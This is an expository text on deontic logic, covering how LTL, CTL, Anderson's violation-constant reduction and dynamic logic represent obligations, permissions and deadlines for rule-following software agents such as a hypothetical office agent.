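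Deontic logicians drop the compliance clause. Neufeld and colleagues keep it, calling it crucial to the exercise, and drop the representation clause. Their purpose explains the choice. The training methods they want to use look for behaviour that makes a given LTL formula true with the highest possible probability, and this helps only if making the formula true is the same as complying. Suppose that a designer trained the office agent to make "unauthorised sending is forbidden" true. The agent would have nothing to learn, because the company's ban is in force whatever the agent does. (If the agent could influence company policy, it might learn to lobby for the ban, and go on leaking records.)

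They keep the compliance formula, which for a single obligation O(p|q) is G(q → p). They add that this formula only characterises the traces that comply and is not meant to stand for "p is obligatory when q".

### One trace under two sets of rules

Another reason to think that LTL has no obligation operator is more direct and doesn't involve compliance. Suppose two companies use the same office agent. The first has the two rules about customer records, and the second has no rules about them. One day the agent does exactly the same things at both companies, including sending a record without authorisation, so the two traces are identical.

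Every LTL formula built from s, a, n and d therefore has the same truth value in both companies, because its truth depends only on the trace. But "the agent is forbidden to send records without authorisation" is true in the first company and false in the second, so no such formula can mean this.

The definition of violation in Neufeld's dissertation includes the missing element. It defines a violation as a statement φ such that the facts of a situation and a normative system together imply "φ is obligatory, and φ is false". For example, opening a certain file breaks a ban on violating patient privacy only if the system also contains a constitutive norm by which opening that file counts as violating privacy. If one hospital has that norm and another does not, the two could have the same log of events even though a violation occurred only at the first.

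More expressive temporal logics do not avoid the problem. The 2018 survey in the Journal of Applied Logics describes CTL\*, which extends LTL with the operator E, meaning "there is a continuation on which". For example, EX p ∧ EX ¬p means that p could be true or false in the next state. The truth of such a formula depends on all the possible runs of a system rather than on a single trace. However, the two companies could have identical systems with the same possible runs, so the same formulas would be true of both. E describes what can happen, and an agent that is able to send a record is not necessarily allowed to send it.

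Standard deontic logic passes the test because its models specify which worlds are acceptable as well as what happens in each world. A model for the first company and a model for the second can therefore match in everything that happens at a world and still differ in which worlds are acceptable relative to it. Governatori points out that axiom D, which requires every world to have at least one acceptable world, formally resembles the requirement in LTL's transition systems that every state have at least one successor. But a state's successors are the states that can come next, whether or not they are acceptable.

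The argument depends on letting the rules vary. For one fixed set of rules, a designer can often find a factual formula that is true exactly when a duty applies. For the Privacy Act's ban on collecting personal information, that formula is ¬C ("there is no court order"). Negation also works correctly in this case, since C is true exactly when the Act permits the collection. But if the legislature amends the Act, or the trace comes from a country with a different statute, ¬C may no longer be true exactly when the ban applies.

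### Adding atoms for norms

The obvious reply is to put the rules into the trace. Let a new atomic statement r, "the company forbids sending records without authorisation", be true in every state where the ban is in force. The first company's trace now contains r and the second company's does not, so an LTL formula can distinguish them. The violation formula becomes F(r ∧ ¬a ∧ s), which is also correct for a company that introduces the ban in March or abolishes it in June. The formula ¬r means that there is no such ban, whereas the negation of G(¬a → ¬s) does not.

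This reply is right that LTL can represent which rules are in force if somebody supplies that information. But LTL treats r as an ordinary atom and attaches no deontic logic to it. Suppose x stands for "sending is obligatory" and y for "sending is forbidden". Both can be true in every state of a trace, although axiom D rules this out. Similarly, an atom for "it is obligatory to notify the officer and keep a log" can be true while an atom for "it is obligatory to notify the officer" is false, even though the first implies the second in standard deontic logic.

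A designer can add the missing principles by hand, for example by requiring G ¬(x ∧ y), but would need a lot of them. The four atomic statements of the office example can be combined into 65,536 statements with different truth conditions, and each needs its own atom to express that it is obligatory. Axiom K relates pairs of statements, so it alone would have more than four billion instances. These counts cover only unconditional obligations about a single moment. If obligations can also concern the future, like the duty to notify before the end of the day, no finite list is long enough, since "notify in one step", "notify in two steps" and so on are all different statements. With an operator, a single axiom covers every case because it applies to any formula that follows the O.

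Nobody would build such a list in practice, and a designer with a few rules needs only a few atoms. The designer or another program then does the deontic reasoning before anyone writes the formulas. A single atom meaning "some norm has been violated", like Viol in the 2018 survey, is even simpler, but it records breaches without showing which duties are in force when nobody breaks them.

### Truth and compliance

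Neufeld and colleagues conclude from their theorem that compliance does not behave like truth. O(p|q) and a permission of ¬p under the same condition cannot both be true, they point out, yet a single trace can comply with each of them separately. Their conclusion about compliance holds up better than what the theorem appears to show about LTL.

Philosophers who study imperatives had already come to a similar view. People can obey or disobey "Close the door", but it is neither true nor false. In *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, Hansen sets out a principle he names after Ota Weinberger: every imperative has a matching factual sentence that is true when somebody carries out the imperative and false when somebody violates it. Hansen says that even authors who deny that imperatives reduce to descriptions accept this, because without such a sentence nobody could understand what the imperative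 demands or check whether anyone had carried it out. A compliance formula is a sentence of this kind, written in LTL. Its existence does not make the imperative true or false, just as G(q → p) does not make p obligatory.

Obeying an imperative also differs from being bound by it. Vranas (2011) gives the example of "Surrender!", which people obey by surrendering but which binds them only if they have a reason to surrender. A soldier who has a reason to surrender may still fight on, and one who has no reason may surrender anyway.

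Conditional imperatives complicate the definition of compliance. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, gives them three possible values. "If you love me, kiss me" is satisfied if you love and kiss the speaker, violated if you love but do not kiss the speaker, and avoided if you do not love the speaker. Neufeld and colleagues' definition counts both satisfaction and avoidance as compliance, so an agent with a permanent authorisation complies with the first office rule whatever it sends. LTL can easily separate the three cases over a whole trace, so merging two of them is a choice. The norm O(p|q) is violated if F(q ∧ ¬p) is true, avoided if G ¬q is true, and satisfied if F q ∧ G(q → p) is true.

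For the ban on unauthorised sending, truth and compliance combine as follows:

| | No unauthorised sending on the trace | Some unauthorised sending on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| **The ban is in force** | the obligation is true, and the agent complies | the obligation is true, and the agent violates it |
| **There is no ban** | the obligation is false, and there is nothing to comply with | the obligation is false, and there is nothing to violate |

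The truth of the obligation depends only on the row, while that of G(¬a → ¬s) depends only on the column. The violation formula F(¬a ∧ s) is true throughout the right-hand column, so it establishes a violation only if somebody has already determined that the ban is in force.

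## Anderson's reduction of obligation to necessity and violation

In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson in the United States and Stig Kanger in Sweden independently defined obligation using a necessity operator and a single atom for violations. An act is forbidden if it makes a violation unavoidable, which can be true whether or not anybody performs the act. Logicians call this a reduction of deontic logic because the only operator it needs is necessity, which is not a deontic notion. The formula □p means "necessarily p", and ◊p means "possibly p" and abbreviates ¬□¬p.

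### Two equivalent definitions

Kanger's definition contains a fixed atomic statement that he read as "what morality prescribes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it the letter d (which has nothing to do here with the end of the working day) and the meaning "all normative demands are met". Whatever must be true if d is true is obligatory:

O(p) = □(d → p)

Anderson started from the opposite case. His violation constant, V, means that a sanction is due or that some norm has been violated, and p is obligatory if p cannot be false without V being true:

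O(p) = □(¬p → V)

According to Smiley's summary of Anderson's idea in *Relative necessity* (1963), an act is forbidden if committing it entails the sanction, and obligatory if omitting it entails the sanction.

Hilpinen and McNamara, in their historical survey of deontic logic, trace the approach to Leibniz, who defined the obligatory as what is necessary for being a good person. Kanger's *New Foundations for Ethical Theory* was circulating as a typescript in 1950 and became a privately distributed pamphlet in 1957. Anderson set out his version in *The Formal Analysis of Normative Systems*, a 1956 technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, and then in a four-page 1958 article in the journal *Mind*.

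The two definitions are equivalent if V is ¬d. By contraposition, d → p is equivalent to ¬p → ¬d, which is then ¬p → V, and equivalent statements remain equivalent with □ in front of them. An act p is then forbidden if □(p → V), and permitted if ◊(d ∧ p), which means that p can be true while all demands are met. It is optional if both p and ¬p are permitted.

If we leave authorisation aside, the company's ban on sending records becomes □(s → V). An agent that sends a record makes both s and V true, which is consistent with the formula. The □ is needed because s → V alone is true on any day when the agent sends nothing, whatever the company's rules are. LTL's G could not replace it, because G(s → V) is likewise true on any run in which the agent never sends a record.

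### Deriving the principles of deontic logic

The definitions need only K, the weakest standard logic of necessity, which has the axiom □(p → q) → (□p → □q) and a rule that makes every theorem necessary. The reduction adds one axiom about norms, ◊d, meaning that it is possible to meet all normative demands. Since ◊d abbreviates ¬□¬d, and ¬d is V, the axiom in Anderson's terms is ¬□V, or that a violation is not inevitable. If a violation were inevitable, □(¬p → V) would be true for every p, so everything would be both obligatory and forbidden.

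Axiom D of standard deontic logic, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, now has a proof:

1. Suppose that p is both, so that □(d → p) and □(d → ¬p).
2. Together these give □(d → (p ∧ ¬p)).
3. By the new axiom, ◊d.
4. Whatever follows necessarily from something possible is itself possible, so ◊(p ∧ ¬p). But no contradiction is possible, so the supposition was false.

The principle that "ought" implies "can", often credited to Kant, takes even less:

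1. Suppose O(p), which is □(d → p).
2. By the new axiom, ◊d.
3. Since p follows necessarily from something possible, ◊p.

Standard deontic logic cannot express this principle, because it has no symbol for possibility. The "can" in the conclusion is rather weak, though. Hilpinen and McNamara point out that Kant's principle is about what an agent is able to do, whereas ◊p only means that p could be true. For example, a notice could reach the data officer today even if the agent has no working email. If ◊ covers only what is still open to a particular agent, the formula comes closer to Kant's principle.

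The rest of standard deontic logic also follows. To derive its axiom K, suppose □(d → (p → q)) and □(d → p). Wherever d is true, p → q and p are both true, so q is true, which gives □(d → q). To derive its rule of necessitation, suppose p is a theorem. Then d → p is also a theorem, and so is □(d → p), by the necessitation rule for □.

### A model with four worlds

A model of the reduction consists of a set of worlds, a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from (possible relative to) each world, and a list of the worlds where V is true. □p is true at a world if p is true in all worlds accessible from it. The axiom ◊d requires every world to have access to at least one world without a violation.

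Suppose the company requires its agent to keep a log (k), forbids it to send records (s), and does not care whether it works through its files in alphabetical order (w). Four worlds are enough to represent this, each of them accessible from all four:

| World | k: keeps a log | s: sends a record | w: works alphabetically | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | false |
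| 3 | true | true | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true | true |

- **Keeping a log is obligatory.** World 4 is the only one where k is false, and V is true there, so □(¬k → V) is true.
- **Sending a record is forbidden.** World 3 is the only one where s is true, and V is true there, so □(s → V) is true.
- **Working alphabetically is optional.** World 1 has w and world 2 does not, and V is false in both, so ◊(d ∧ w) and ◊(d ∧ ¬w) are both true.

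All of this holds at every world, including world 3, where the agent is breaking the ban and the ban is still in force.

The second company has no rules, so its model has the same four worlds with V false in all of them. This makes □(s → V) false, because s is true and V is false in world 3. In world 1, the agent's behaviour and the value of V are the same for both companies, but □(s → V) still distinguishes them, because its truth at world 1 depends on whether V is true at world 3.

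The theorems of the reduction that contain only O and ordinary connectives are exactly the theorems of standard deontic logic. The derivations above show that the reduction proves every theorem of standard deontic logic. For the converse, any model of standard deontic logic can be turned into a model of the reduction by treating the acceptable worlds as the accessible ones and making d true everywhere. Then □(d → p) is true at exactly the worlds where O(p) was, so any formula that failed in the old model fails in the new one.

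### Making necessity imply truth

In that last construction, V is false at every world in the new model, including any where an agent breaks a rule in the old one. System K allows this because a world need not be accessible from itself. The definition therefore requires V to be true at any accessible world where a rule is broken, but not necessarily at the agent's own world if a rule is broken there. This is a serious gap for a constant that is supposed to record violations.

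Axiom T, □p → p, closes it. If p is obligatory, T turns □(¬p → V) into ¬p → V, so an agent that fails to bring about p makes V true. T also yields a theorem that standard deontic logic lacks:

1. As just shown, O(p) and ¬p together imply V.
2. "O(p) and ¬p" is the negation of O(p) → p, so ¬(O(p) → p) → V is a theorem.
3. Every theorem is necessary, so □(¬(O(p) → p) → V).
4. By Anderson's definition, this is O(O(p) → p).

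The theorem O(O(k) → k) means that it is obligatory for obligations to be fulfilled. Standard deontic logic does not contain it, as a model with three worlds i, j and h shows. Only j is acceptable relative to i, and only h is acceptable relative to j or to h. Let k mean that the agent keeps a log, and let k be false at j and true at h. At j, keeping a log is obligatory but the agent does not do it, so O(k) → k is false there, and O(O(k) → k) is therefore false at i.

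For example, the company's rules at i might not require a log, and might allow the company either to introduce such a requirement or not. In j, the company has introduced one and the agent ignores it, so j violates its own rules but not those of i. Once the reduction includes T, it cannot represent this difference, because it has only one V, and V is true at j if the agent breaks j's own rules.

Hilpinen and McNamara conclude that standard deontic logic is too weak by the standards of the reduction, since Leibniz, Anderson and Kanger all meant a kind of necessity that implies truth. They find O(O(p) → p) plausible for what ought to be the case. The formula is less obviously right for a rulebook, which may not concern rules that nobody has adopted yet.

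### If whatever is true is necessary

Determinism, in its simplest form, is the principle that whatever is true is necessary, p → □p. Paul McNamara, in a handbook version of the encyclopedia entry, proves that adding it to the reduction makes O(p) equivalent to p:

- **From p to O(p).** If p is true, determinism gives □p. Whatever is necessary is also necessary given d, so □(d → p), which is O(p).
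- **From O(p) to p.** Suppose O(p) is true and p is false. Determinism gives □¬p, and O(¬p) follows as before. But axiom D excludes O(p) together with O(¬p).

Under determinism, then, whatever happens is obligatory, whatever does not happen is forbidden, and nothing is optional. The problem is that if V were ever true, determinism would make it necessary, which the axiom ¬□V rules out. So under determinism the axiom is equivalent to the claim that nobody ever violates a norm.

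Ernst Mally's 1926 system, the first formal deontic logic, had the same defect without assuming determinism, because "p is obligatory" and "p" were provably equivalent in it. The collapse is a reason to choose the range of □ carefully in Anderson's reduction. A determinist can accept that every event follows from earlier ones and still let □ cover situations with a different past.

Designers of software agents can produce the collapse by accident. If a policy assigns one action to each state and the environment is deterministic, only one run is possible from each starting point. If □ covers only that run, then either the run contains a violation and the axiom ◊d fails, or it contains none and everything the agent does is obligatory. Avoiding this requires □ to cover all the actions available to the agent, including those its policy never selects.

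### What the constant means

A definition of obligation should not rely on the concept of obligation. But V means that somebody has violated a norm, and it is hard to explain a violation except as a failure to do something obligatory. Kanger's constant has the same problem, since "all normative demands are met" seems to mean that all obligations are fulfilled.

Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, proves that this is what it means. He lists the readings that logicians have proposed, among them "the good state of affairs", "the law" and "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose", and comments that most of them "sound like poetry rather than logic". He then adds quantifiers over statements, so that ∀p(O(p) → p) means "every obligation is fulfilled", and shows that d is equivalent to it:

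- If d is true and p is obligatory, then □(d → p), so by axiom T d → p is true, and hence p. Every obligation is therefore fulfilled.
- If every obligation is fulfilled, then so is the obligation that d. There is always such an obligation, because O(d) is □(d → d). So d is true.

Lokhorst also reverses the reduction. In sufficiently strong systems, he takes O as basic, defines d as "every obligation is fulfilled", and proves that O(p) is equivalent to □(d → p). Logic alone therefore gives no reason to treat d as more fundamental than O.

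One could reply by defining the constant without mentioning obligation. For example, d could mean "ideal circumstances obtain", but circumstances may be ideal in ways that go beyond duty. If an ideal office agent also wrote a friendly note to every customer, the definition would make friendly notes obligatory. Anderson originally interpreted V in terms of sanctions. If V means that somebody has actually imposed a sanction, the definition is not circular, but it gives the wrong result for an agent that leaks a record and is never caught. V more plausibly means liability to a sanction, but if being liable to a sanction means that others are permitted to impose it, the definition again relies on a deontic notion.

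The sanction reading also has trouble with duties that nobody may enforce. Many philosophers think these include some imperfect obligations, such as a duty to give to charity that leaves open how much and to whom. Neglecting such a duty makes no one liable to a sanction, so on this reading it would not be an obligation. Reading V as "a norm has been violated" includes these duties, but the definition of obligation then appears circular.

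The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to keep that reading. Perhaps nobody can violate a mere ideal, so violated norms are only some of the norms that people fail to live up to. Defining obligation as what must hold unless some norm is violated would then not be obviously circular. But this depends on explaining "violated" without mentioning duties, which the suggestion does not do.

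The circularity matters if the reduction is meant to explain what obligation is. It does not affect the proofs, which treat V as an atom and never use its meaning. But somebody has to decide in which worlds V is true before the formulas are of any use, and in the four-world model that decision already encoded the company's rules.

### Which kind of necessity

If □ stands for logical necessity, □(s → V) is false, because a company could let its agent send records freely without contradiction. The formula is also false if □ stands for physical necessity, since no law of nature connects sending a record with a violation. The definition gives the right results in the four-world model because the first company's rules apply in every accessible world. There □ means something like "in every situation that could arise under these rules", so the norms affect which worlds □ covers as well as where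 V is true.

The alternative is to put the rules into the constant d. According to Lokhorst, Smiley read d as the content of an unspecified moral code. If the code consists of the company's two rules, then d is k ∧ ¬s, and d → ¬s is a logical truth. □ can then be logical necessity, and O(p) means that the code entails p. However, logical entailments hold in every world, so O(¬s) remains true in a world where the company has repealed its ban. The formula describes what a particular code requires, not whether that code is in force.

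### Irrelevant necessities

On either reading, □p → O(p) is a theorem, which the proof of the collapse relied on. So it is obligatory that two and two make four, and that the agent either sends a record or does not. Standard deontic logic already makes logical truths obligatory, but the reduction extends this to everything necessary in the sense of □. If □ covers only what is physically possible, it is obligatory that the agent's messages travel no faster than light. Many people would say that an obligation must be possible to violate, at least in principle.

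The fault lies in the conditional. □(¬p → V) is true whenever ¬p is impossible, even if p has no connection with any norm. Anderson was a founder of relevance logic, in which "if A, then B" requires A to have some bearing on B, and in *Some nasty problems in the formal logic of ethics* (1967) he applied it to his own definition. As Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, describes it, Anderson took the relevance logic R, added V, and defined O(p) as ¬p ⇒ V, where ⇒ is relevant implication. ("Eubouliatic" is Anderson's word for the logic of prudence, safety and risk.)

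In R, a conditional can be a theorem only if its two parts share an atomic statement. "The agent neither sends a record nor refrains from sending one" does not contain V, so it does not relevantly imply V as a matter of logic, and its negation is no longer automatically obligatory. However, axiom D now needs a separate assumption, ¬(d ⇒ ¬d), which Anderson called the axiom of avoidance.

The logic of obligation that results is surprisingly compact. Lou Goble had described it with five axioms and a rule in addition to R. In his 2006 paper Lokhorst proves that two axioms are enough:

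- O(O(p) ⇒ p)
- (p ⇒ q) ⇒ (O(p) ⇒ O(q))

One of the two foundations of Anderson's later system is thus the theorem missing from standard deontic logic. Lokhorst also shows that a version of Mally's logic based on R does not collapse, since neither "if p, then O(p)" nor its converse is a theorem.

But Anderson's relevant system has odd theorems of its own. In it, p implies O(P(p)), so if the agent sends a record, sending records ought to be permitted. The system also makes O(p ⇒ q) equivalent to p ⇒ O(q), which removes a distinction that matters for Chisholm's puzzle about duties after a breach. Goble, Edwin Mares and Robert McArthur objected to these consequences. Goble and Mares preferred to restore the necessity operator and define O(p) as □(d ⇒ p), where ⇒ is still relevant implication. This generally blocks the odd theorems, and □p still does not imply O(p), because p does not relevantly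 imply that d implies p.

Relevance logic answers the objection about irrelevant necessities, but only together with a □ whose range again needs explaining. The objection about circularity remains, because Lokhorst's proof that d means "every obligation is fulfilled" also works in these systems. *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered* (Standefer 2026) criticises Goble's proposals and develops relevant deontic logics in which the obligation operator is primitive.

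### Violations by named agents

A single V does not record who has violated a norm or whom the violation wronged. To address this, Stef Frijters replaces the constant with a predicate in a paper in the proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). Q(a) means that agent a has fulfilled its obligations or, in a reading closer to Leibniz, that a is a good person. "Agent a is obliged to bring about p" becomes □(Q(a) → p). A second predicate, Q₂(a, b), means that a has not wronged b, and □(Q₂(a, b) → p) expresses a duty that a owes to b. For example, the office agent could owe it to a customer not to leak the customer's record, and to the company to keep a log.

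Frijters proves, for a family of logics whose obligation operators carry the names of agents, that a formula is a theorem exactly when its translation into necessity and the predicate Q is a theorem. Not every formula can be translated back, because the language with Q can express more. For instance, □((k ∧ ¬s) → Q(a)) means that keeping a log and sending no records is enough for the agent to have met all its obligations. This formula is true in the four-world model if Q(a) replaces d, but a list of the agent's obligations does not imply it, because the list may be incomplete.

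## Violation constants in logics of action and time

In 1988 the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer moved Anderson's definition from the logic of necessity to dynamic logic, which describes the effects of running programs. In his retrospective *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, Meyer (2019) writes that he made the change because Anderson's reduction had unwanted theorems and because it applied to statements, although most examples of duties are about actions.

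### Actions that lead to a violation

In dynamic logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every way of performing action α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one way of performing it. Meyer kept the constant V and defined the deontic terms as follows:

- **α is forbidden:** [α]V
- **α is permitted:** ⟨α⟩¬V, the negation of "α is forbidden"
- **α is obligatory:** [not-α]V, where not-α means doing something other than α

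If nobody has authorised a transfer, [send]V is true for the office agent whether or not the agent sends anything, because the formula depends only on what would follow if the agent did. LTL can easily state that somebody actually performs an action, but Meyer concedes that dynamic logic cannot. Dynamic logic can therefore express the prohibition but not a breach of it.

The hardest part was defining "doing something other than α". Meyer wanted two different actions with the same effect to remain different, so not-α excludes only α itself, not other actions with the same result. He also wanted a duty to perform a sequence of two actions to split into a duty for each step. If an agent must log a request and then answer it, it must log the request and, once it has done so, must answer it. This works only if failing to do "α, then β" means either not doing α, or doing α and then not β. The resulting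 semantics is complicated enough that later papers often allow only the negation of single actions.

Because an action can have several possible outcomes, "forbidden" can also be defined in more than one way. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* compares two definitions, on which an action is forbidden if every execution leads to a violation, or if at least one does, and finds that both produce implausible theorems. Meyer's retrospective gives an example for each definition. On the first, which is Meyer's own, permission to post a letter implies permission to post it or burn it. On the second, an action is permitted only if every execution avoids a violation, so permission to fire a gun implies permission to fire it while aiming at the president.

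Another problem with Meyer's original system is that whether a sequence of actions is permitted depends only on the state in which it ends. If opening a door is permitted after killing the president, then killing the president and then opening the door is permitted too. Ron van der Meyden responded in 1996 by marking individual steps as permitted, so that a sequence is permitted only if all its steps are. A temporal logic can also take account of intermediate states, because its formulas can refer to every state on a path.

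### Branching time and deadlines

In branching-time logic, a state can have several possible successors, and each way of continuing from it is a path. The best-known version, computation tree logic (CTL), puts the quantifier A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator. AG φ means that φ is true in every state the system can reach from the current one, and EF φ means that φ is true in at least one of those states. AG and EF are duals, since EF φ is equivalent to ¬AG ¬φ.

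AG is therefore a natural replacement for Anderson's □. "It is obligatory that p" becomes AG(¬p → V), and "p is permitted" becomes EF(p ∧ ¬V). E by itself describes only what can happen, but the models also represent the rules by specifying where V is true.

*Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) extended the approach to duties with a time limit. *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (Broersen, 2006) later explained why the time limit is needed. A duty to stop smoking some day has the same weakness as F B in the Privacy Act formulas, because one can put it off on any given day without violating it. Broersen accepts the objection that burning a library book violates a duty to return it, even without a due date. But he replies that the duty is to bring the book back, not merely to keep it intact, and that nobody can destroy their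 own ability to stop smoking.

The same four researchers give a definition in Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*. An agent is obliged to achieve p before deadline d if, on every path, V is true whenever d arrives and the agent has not achieved p beforehand. Apart from a refinement about agency, the formula is:

O(p before d) = ¬E(¬p U (d ∧ ¬V))

In words, no path reaches the deadline with p still missing and no violation.

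Take the office agent's duty to notify the data officer (n) before the working day ends (d). Suppose it has just sent a record without authorisation, and can now either notify the officer or do nothing:

| State | True statements | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| x0 | s | x1 or x2 |
| x1 | n | x3 |
| x2 | none | x4 |
| x3 | d | x3, forever |
| x4 | d, V | x4, forever |

The only state where d is true and V is false is x3, and every path from x0 to x3 passes through x1, where the agent gives notice. So E(¬n U (d ∧ ¬V)) is false at x0, and the obligation is true there whichever way the agent goes. If the company had no such rule, V would be false at x4. The path x0, x2, x4 would then reach the end of the day with neither notice nor violation, and the obligation would be false.

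An agent that gives notice produces the trace x0, x1, x3 in both companies. The companies differ at x4, which this agent never visits, so the definition needs to quantify over paths.

The refinement about agency deals with cases where the required result, p, comes about by luck. Dignum and colleagues describe a person who has to write the introduction to a paper but doesn't, so a co-author eventually writes it. If the duty is personal, this should not count as compliance. They therefore replace p with "the agent sees to it that p", an operator whose effect comes one time step later.

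They also found a flaw in their definition. The formula is true if the agent will achieve p before the deadline on every path, so the agent is obliged to do whatever it is going to do anyway. For example, if x2 is removed from the table, the agent can only give notice, and it is then obliged to do so even in a company without the rule. The definition requires a violation if the agent fails, and they suspected that it should also require that a violation occur only if the agent fails.

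Their second definition requires the deadline to arrive on every path, with no violation before it. If the agent has achieved p by then, no violation ever follows. If it has not, V stays true forever. This excludes some of the accidental duties that the first definition allowed, but not all of them. With x2 removed, the remaining path has a notice, then a deadline, and never a violation, so the agent still counts as obliged to notify.

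### The robot that happens to wear a hat

In branching time, such accidental duties arise only when the agent has no alternative. If LTL's G replaces □, they also arise when the agent has an alternative but does not take it.

Suppose a company's reception robot can put on a hat or take it off at any time, and the company has no dress code. One day the robot keeps its hat on all day. G(¬hat → V) is true of that day's trace, since the trace contains no hatless state. If G replaces □ in Anderson's definition, it follows that the robot was obliged to wear its hat. AG(¬hat → V) is false, because the robot could have reached a hatless state without a violation.

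With a dress code, V would be true in every hatless state. The two formulas then compare as follows:

| Dress code? | What the robot does | G(¬hat → V) | AG(¬hat → V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | keeps its hat on | true | true |
| yes | takes its hat off | true | true |
| no | keeps its hat on | true | false |
| no | takes its hat off | false | false |

The LTL formula is wrong in only one row, which covers everything an agent refrains from doing for reasons unrelated to the rules. Most of what any agent refrains from doing falls in that row.

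The AG encoding can also fail. If the manufacturer glued the hat on, no hatless state would be reachable, so AG(¬hat → V) would be true even without a dress code. This is Anderson's old problem that whatever is necessary is obligatory.

Model checkers apply an LTL formula to a whole system and count it as true if it holds on every trace from the starting state. Read this way, G(¬hat → V) is true of exactly the same systems as AG(¬hat → V), so LTL can express a single obligation about a whole system after all. However, it cannot express the absence of that obligation. The robot without a dress code has traces on which G(¬hat → V) is true and others on which it is false, so neither the formula nor its negation holds of the system.

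### Why LTL cannot express permission

The absence of a prohibition is a weak permission, and in branching time the permission to send records is EF(s ∧ ¬V). No LTL formula is true of exactly the same systems. The proof uses a fact that Kfoury (2018) recommends, in the course handout *Model-Checking*, for comparing the two logics: if an LTL formula is true of a system, it remains true when some of the system's paths are removed, because it must hold on every path.

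Suppose a system starts in a state where s and V are both false, and there are two paths from there. On one, the agent moves to a state where s is true and V is false, and stays there. On the other, the agent moves to a state where both are false, and stays there.

1. EF(s ∧ ¬V) is true of this system because of the first path.
2. Suppose that an LTL formula φ is equivalent to EF(s ∧ ¬V). Then φ is also true of the system.
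3. Remove the first path. By Kfoury's fact, φ is still true.
4. But now the agent cannot reach any state where s is true, so EF(s ∧ ¬V) is false, and φ is not equivalent to it.

An LTL formula must hold on every run, so removing runs from a system that satisfies it cannot make it false. Kfoury leaves it as an exercise to find a CTL formula for which this fails. The permission formula is one, because it requires that an option exist, and removing runs can remove that option.

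EF(s ∧ ¬V) covers only permissions that the agent is able to use. If a company unplugs its mail server so that its agent cannot send records, the formula is false, even though the company has not forbidden sending them. This is a fair objection to step 4's formula as an account of permission, but it does not affect the proof.

In practice, a designer can get around this result by using a model checker to test whether G(s → V) holds. If it does not, the checker returns a trace on which the agent sends a record without a violation, which shows that sending is permitted. Such traces are an attraction of LTL. Rensink (2026) notes in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* that an LTL counterexample is just a trace that violates the property, which makes it easier to understand than evidence about a CTL formula. For CTL, Rensink has to work out what minimal evidence is for each operator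 and how to draw it.

However, the designer learns about the permission from a failed check, not from a formula, and so cannot use it inside a larger rule. Section 3 of Governatori's Privacy Act requires such a rule, because it forbids collecting medical information (D) if collecting personal information (A) is forbidden. In branching time this is AG(A → V) → AG(D → V). The same method shows that LTL has no equivalent. Suppose one path in a system leads to A without V and another leads to D without V. The conditional is true because AG(A → V) is false. Removing the first path makes AG(A → V) true and leaves AG(D → V) false, so the conditional becomes false.

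(CTL has gaps of its own. Kfoury points out that no CTL formula is equivalent to LTL's F G p, "from some point on, p is always true". CTL\* can express everything that either of them can.)

LTL can still contain V if somebody defines it. The formula G(V ↔ (s ∧ ¬a)) makes V true exactly when the agent sends a record without authorisation. Every trace that satisfies this definition also satisfies G((s ∧ ¬a) → V), so the formula that was supposed to state the obligation only repeats part of the definition. Somebody has to work out beforehand what is obligatory, as with the formulas that Alechina and colleagues wrote for the Privacy Act.

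### A separate constant for each norm

Both Meyer's system and the deadline logic have trouble with an agent that has already broken a rule. In the table of states, V stays true forever on every path from x4, so by the first deadline definition the agent is obliged at x4 to do everything before d, including to sing. In Meyer's system, an action that leaves an existing violation in place leads to a state where V is true and is therefore forbidden, so after a leak the agent is forbidden even to answer the telephone.

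Meyer describes two remedies that he and his colleagues tried. One classifies an action by comparing the states before and after it. An action that introduces a violation into a state that had none is a deterioration, an action that removes a violation is an improvement, and an action that does neither, such as answering the telephone after a leak, is indifferent.

The other remedy is to give every norm its own constant. Let V₁ mean that the agent has broken the rule about sending and V₂ that it has broken the rule about notifying. After an unauthorised transfer, V₁ is true whatever the agent does next, but V₂ still depends on whether it gives notice in time. A single V would be true either way, so the second rule would have no effect on it. Meyer reports that separate constants are enough to represent several of the standard puzzles about duties after a breach.

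One constant per norm is still too few for recurring duties. Rent is due every month under the same norm, but Dignum and colleagues note that each month's payment is a different obligation. The problem is worse under their second definition, which requires that no violation ever follow a punctual payment. By that definition, a tenant who pays in March and defaults in April had no obligation to pay in March. They propose giving each obligation a unique identifier, which would also record what caused each violation and help in choosing a sanction.

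The identifiers can prevent the logic from detecting conflicts between norms. In their example, someone has an obligation to pay a conference fee, and then a budget cut brings a ban on paying for any conference. With one constant, the two norms are □(¬pay → V) and □(pay → V). Together they make V unavoidable, which contradicts the axiom that a violation is not inevitable, so the logic detects the conflict. With two constants, they become □(¬pay → V₁) and □(pay → V₂). Each violation is then avoidable on its own, and nothing in the logic connects them. A designer can restore this check by adding the axiom ◊(¬V₁ ∧ ¬V₂), which means it is possible to break neither norm, but other connections between the norms remain lost.

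Dignum and colleagues suggest labelling each violation with the content of the violated obligation (who must do what, and by when). This would allow general principles, for example that an agent which misses a late deadline for a task has also missed any earlier deadline for it. But a symbol that takes a statement as its argument is no longer a constant, and they observe that the violations then become modal operators themselves. This reintroduces a deontic operator, which Anderson's reduction was supposed to make unnecessary.

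Broersen varies the idea by writing the bad consequence into the obligation itself. In an example from Dutch traffic law, drivers must indicate direction before they turn off, or else become liable to a fine. The consequence can be any condition. If it is a contradiction, it can never come about, so nobody can break the norm, which becomes a hard constraint on what the agent can do. If it is a tautology, it is true whatever the agent does, and the norm no longer separates good conduct from bad.

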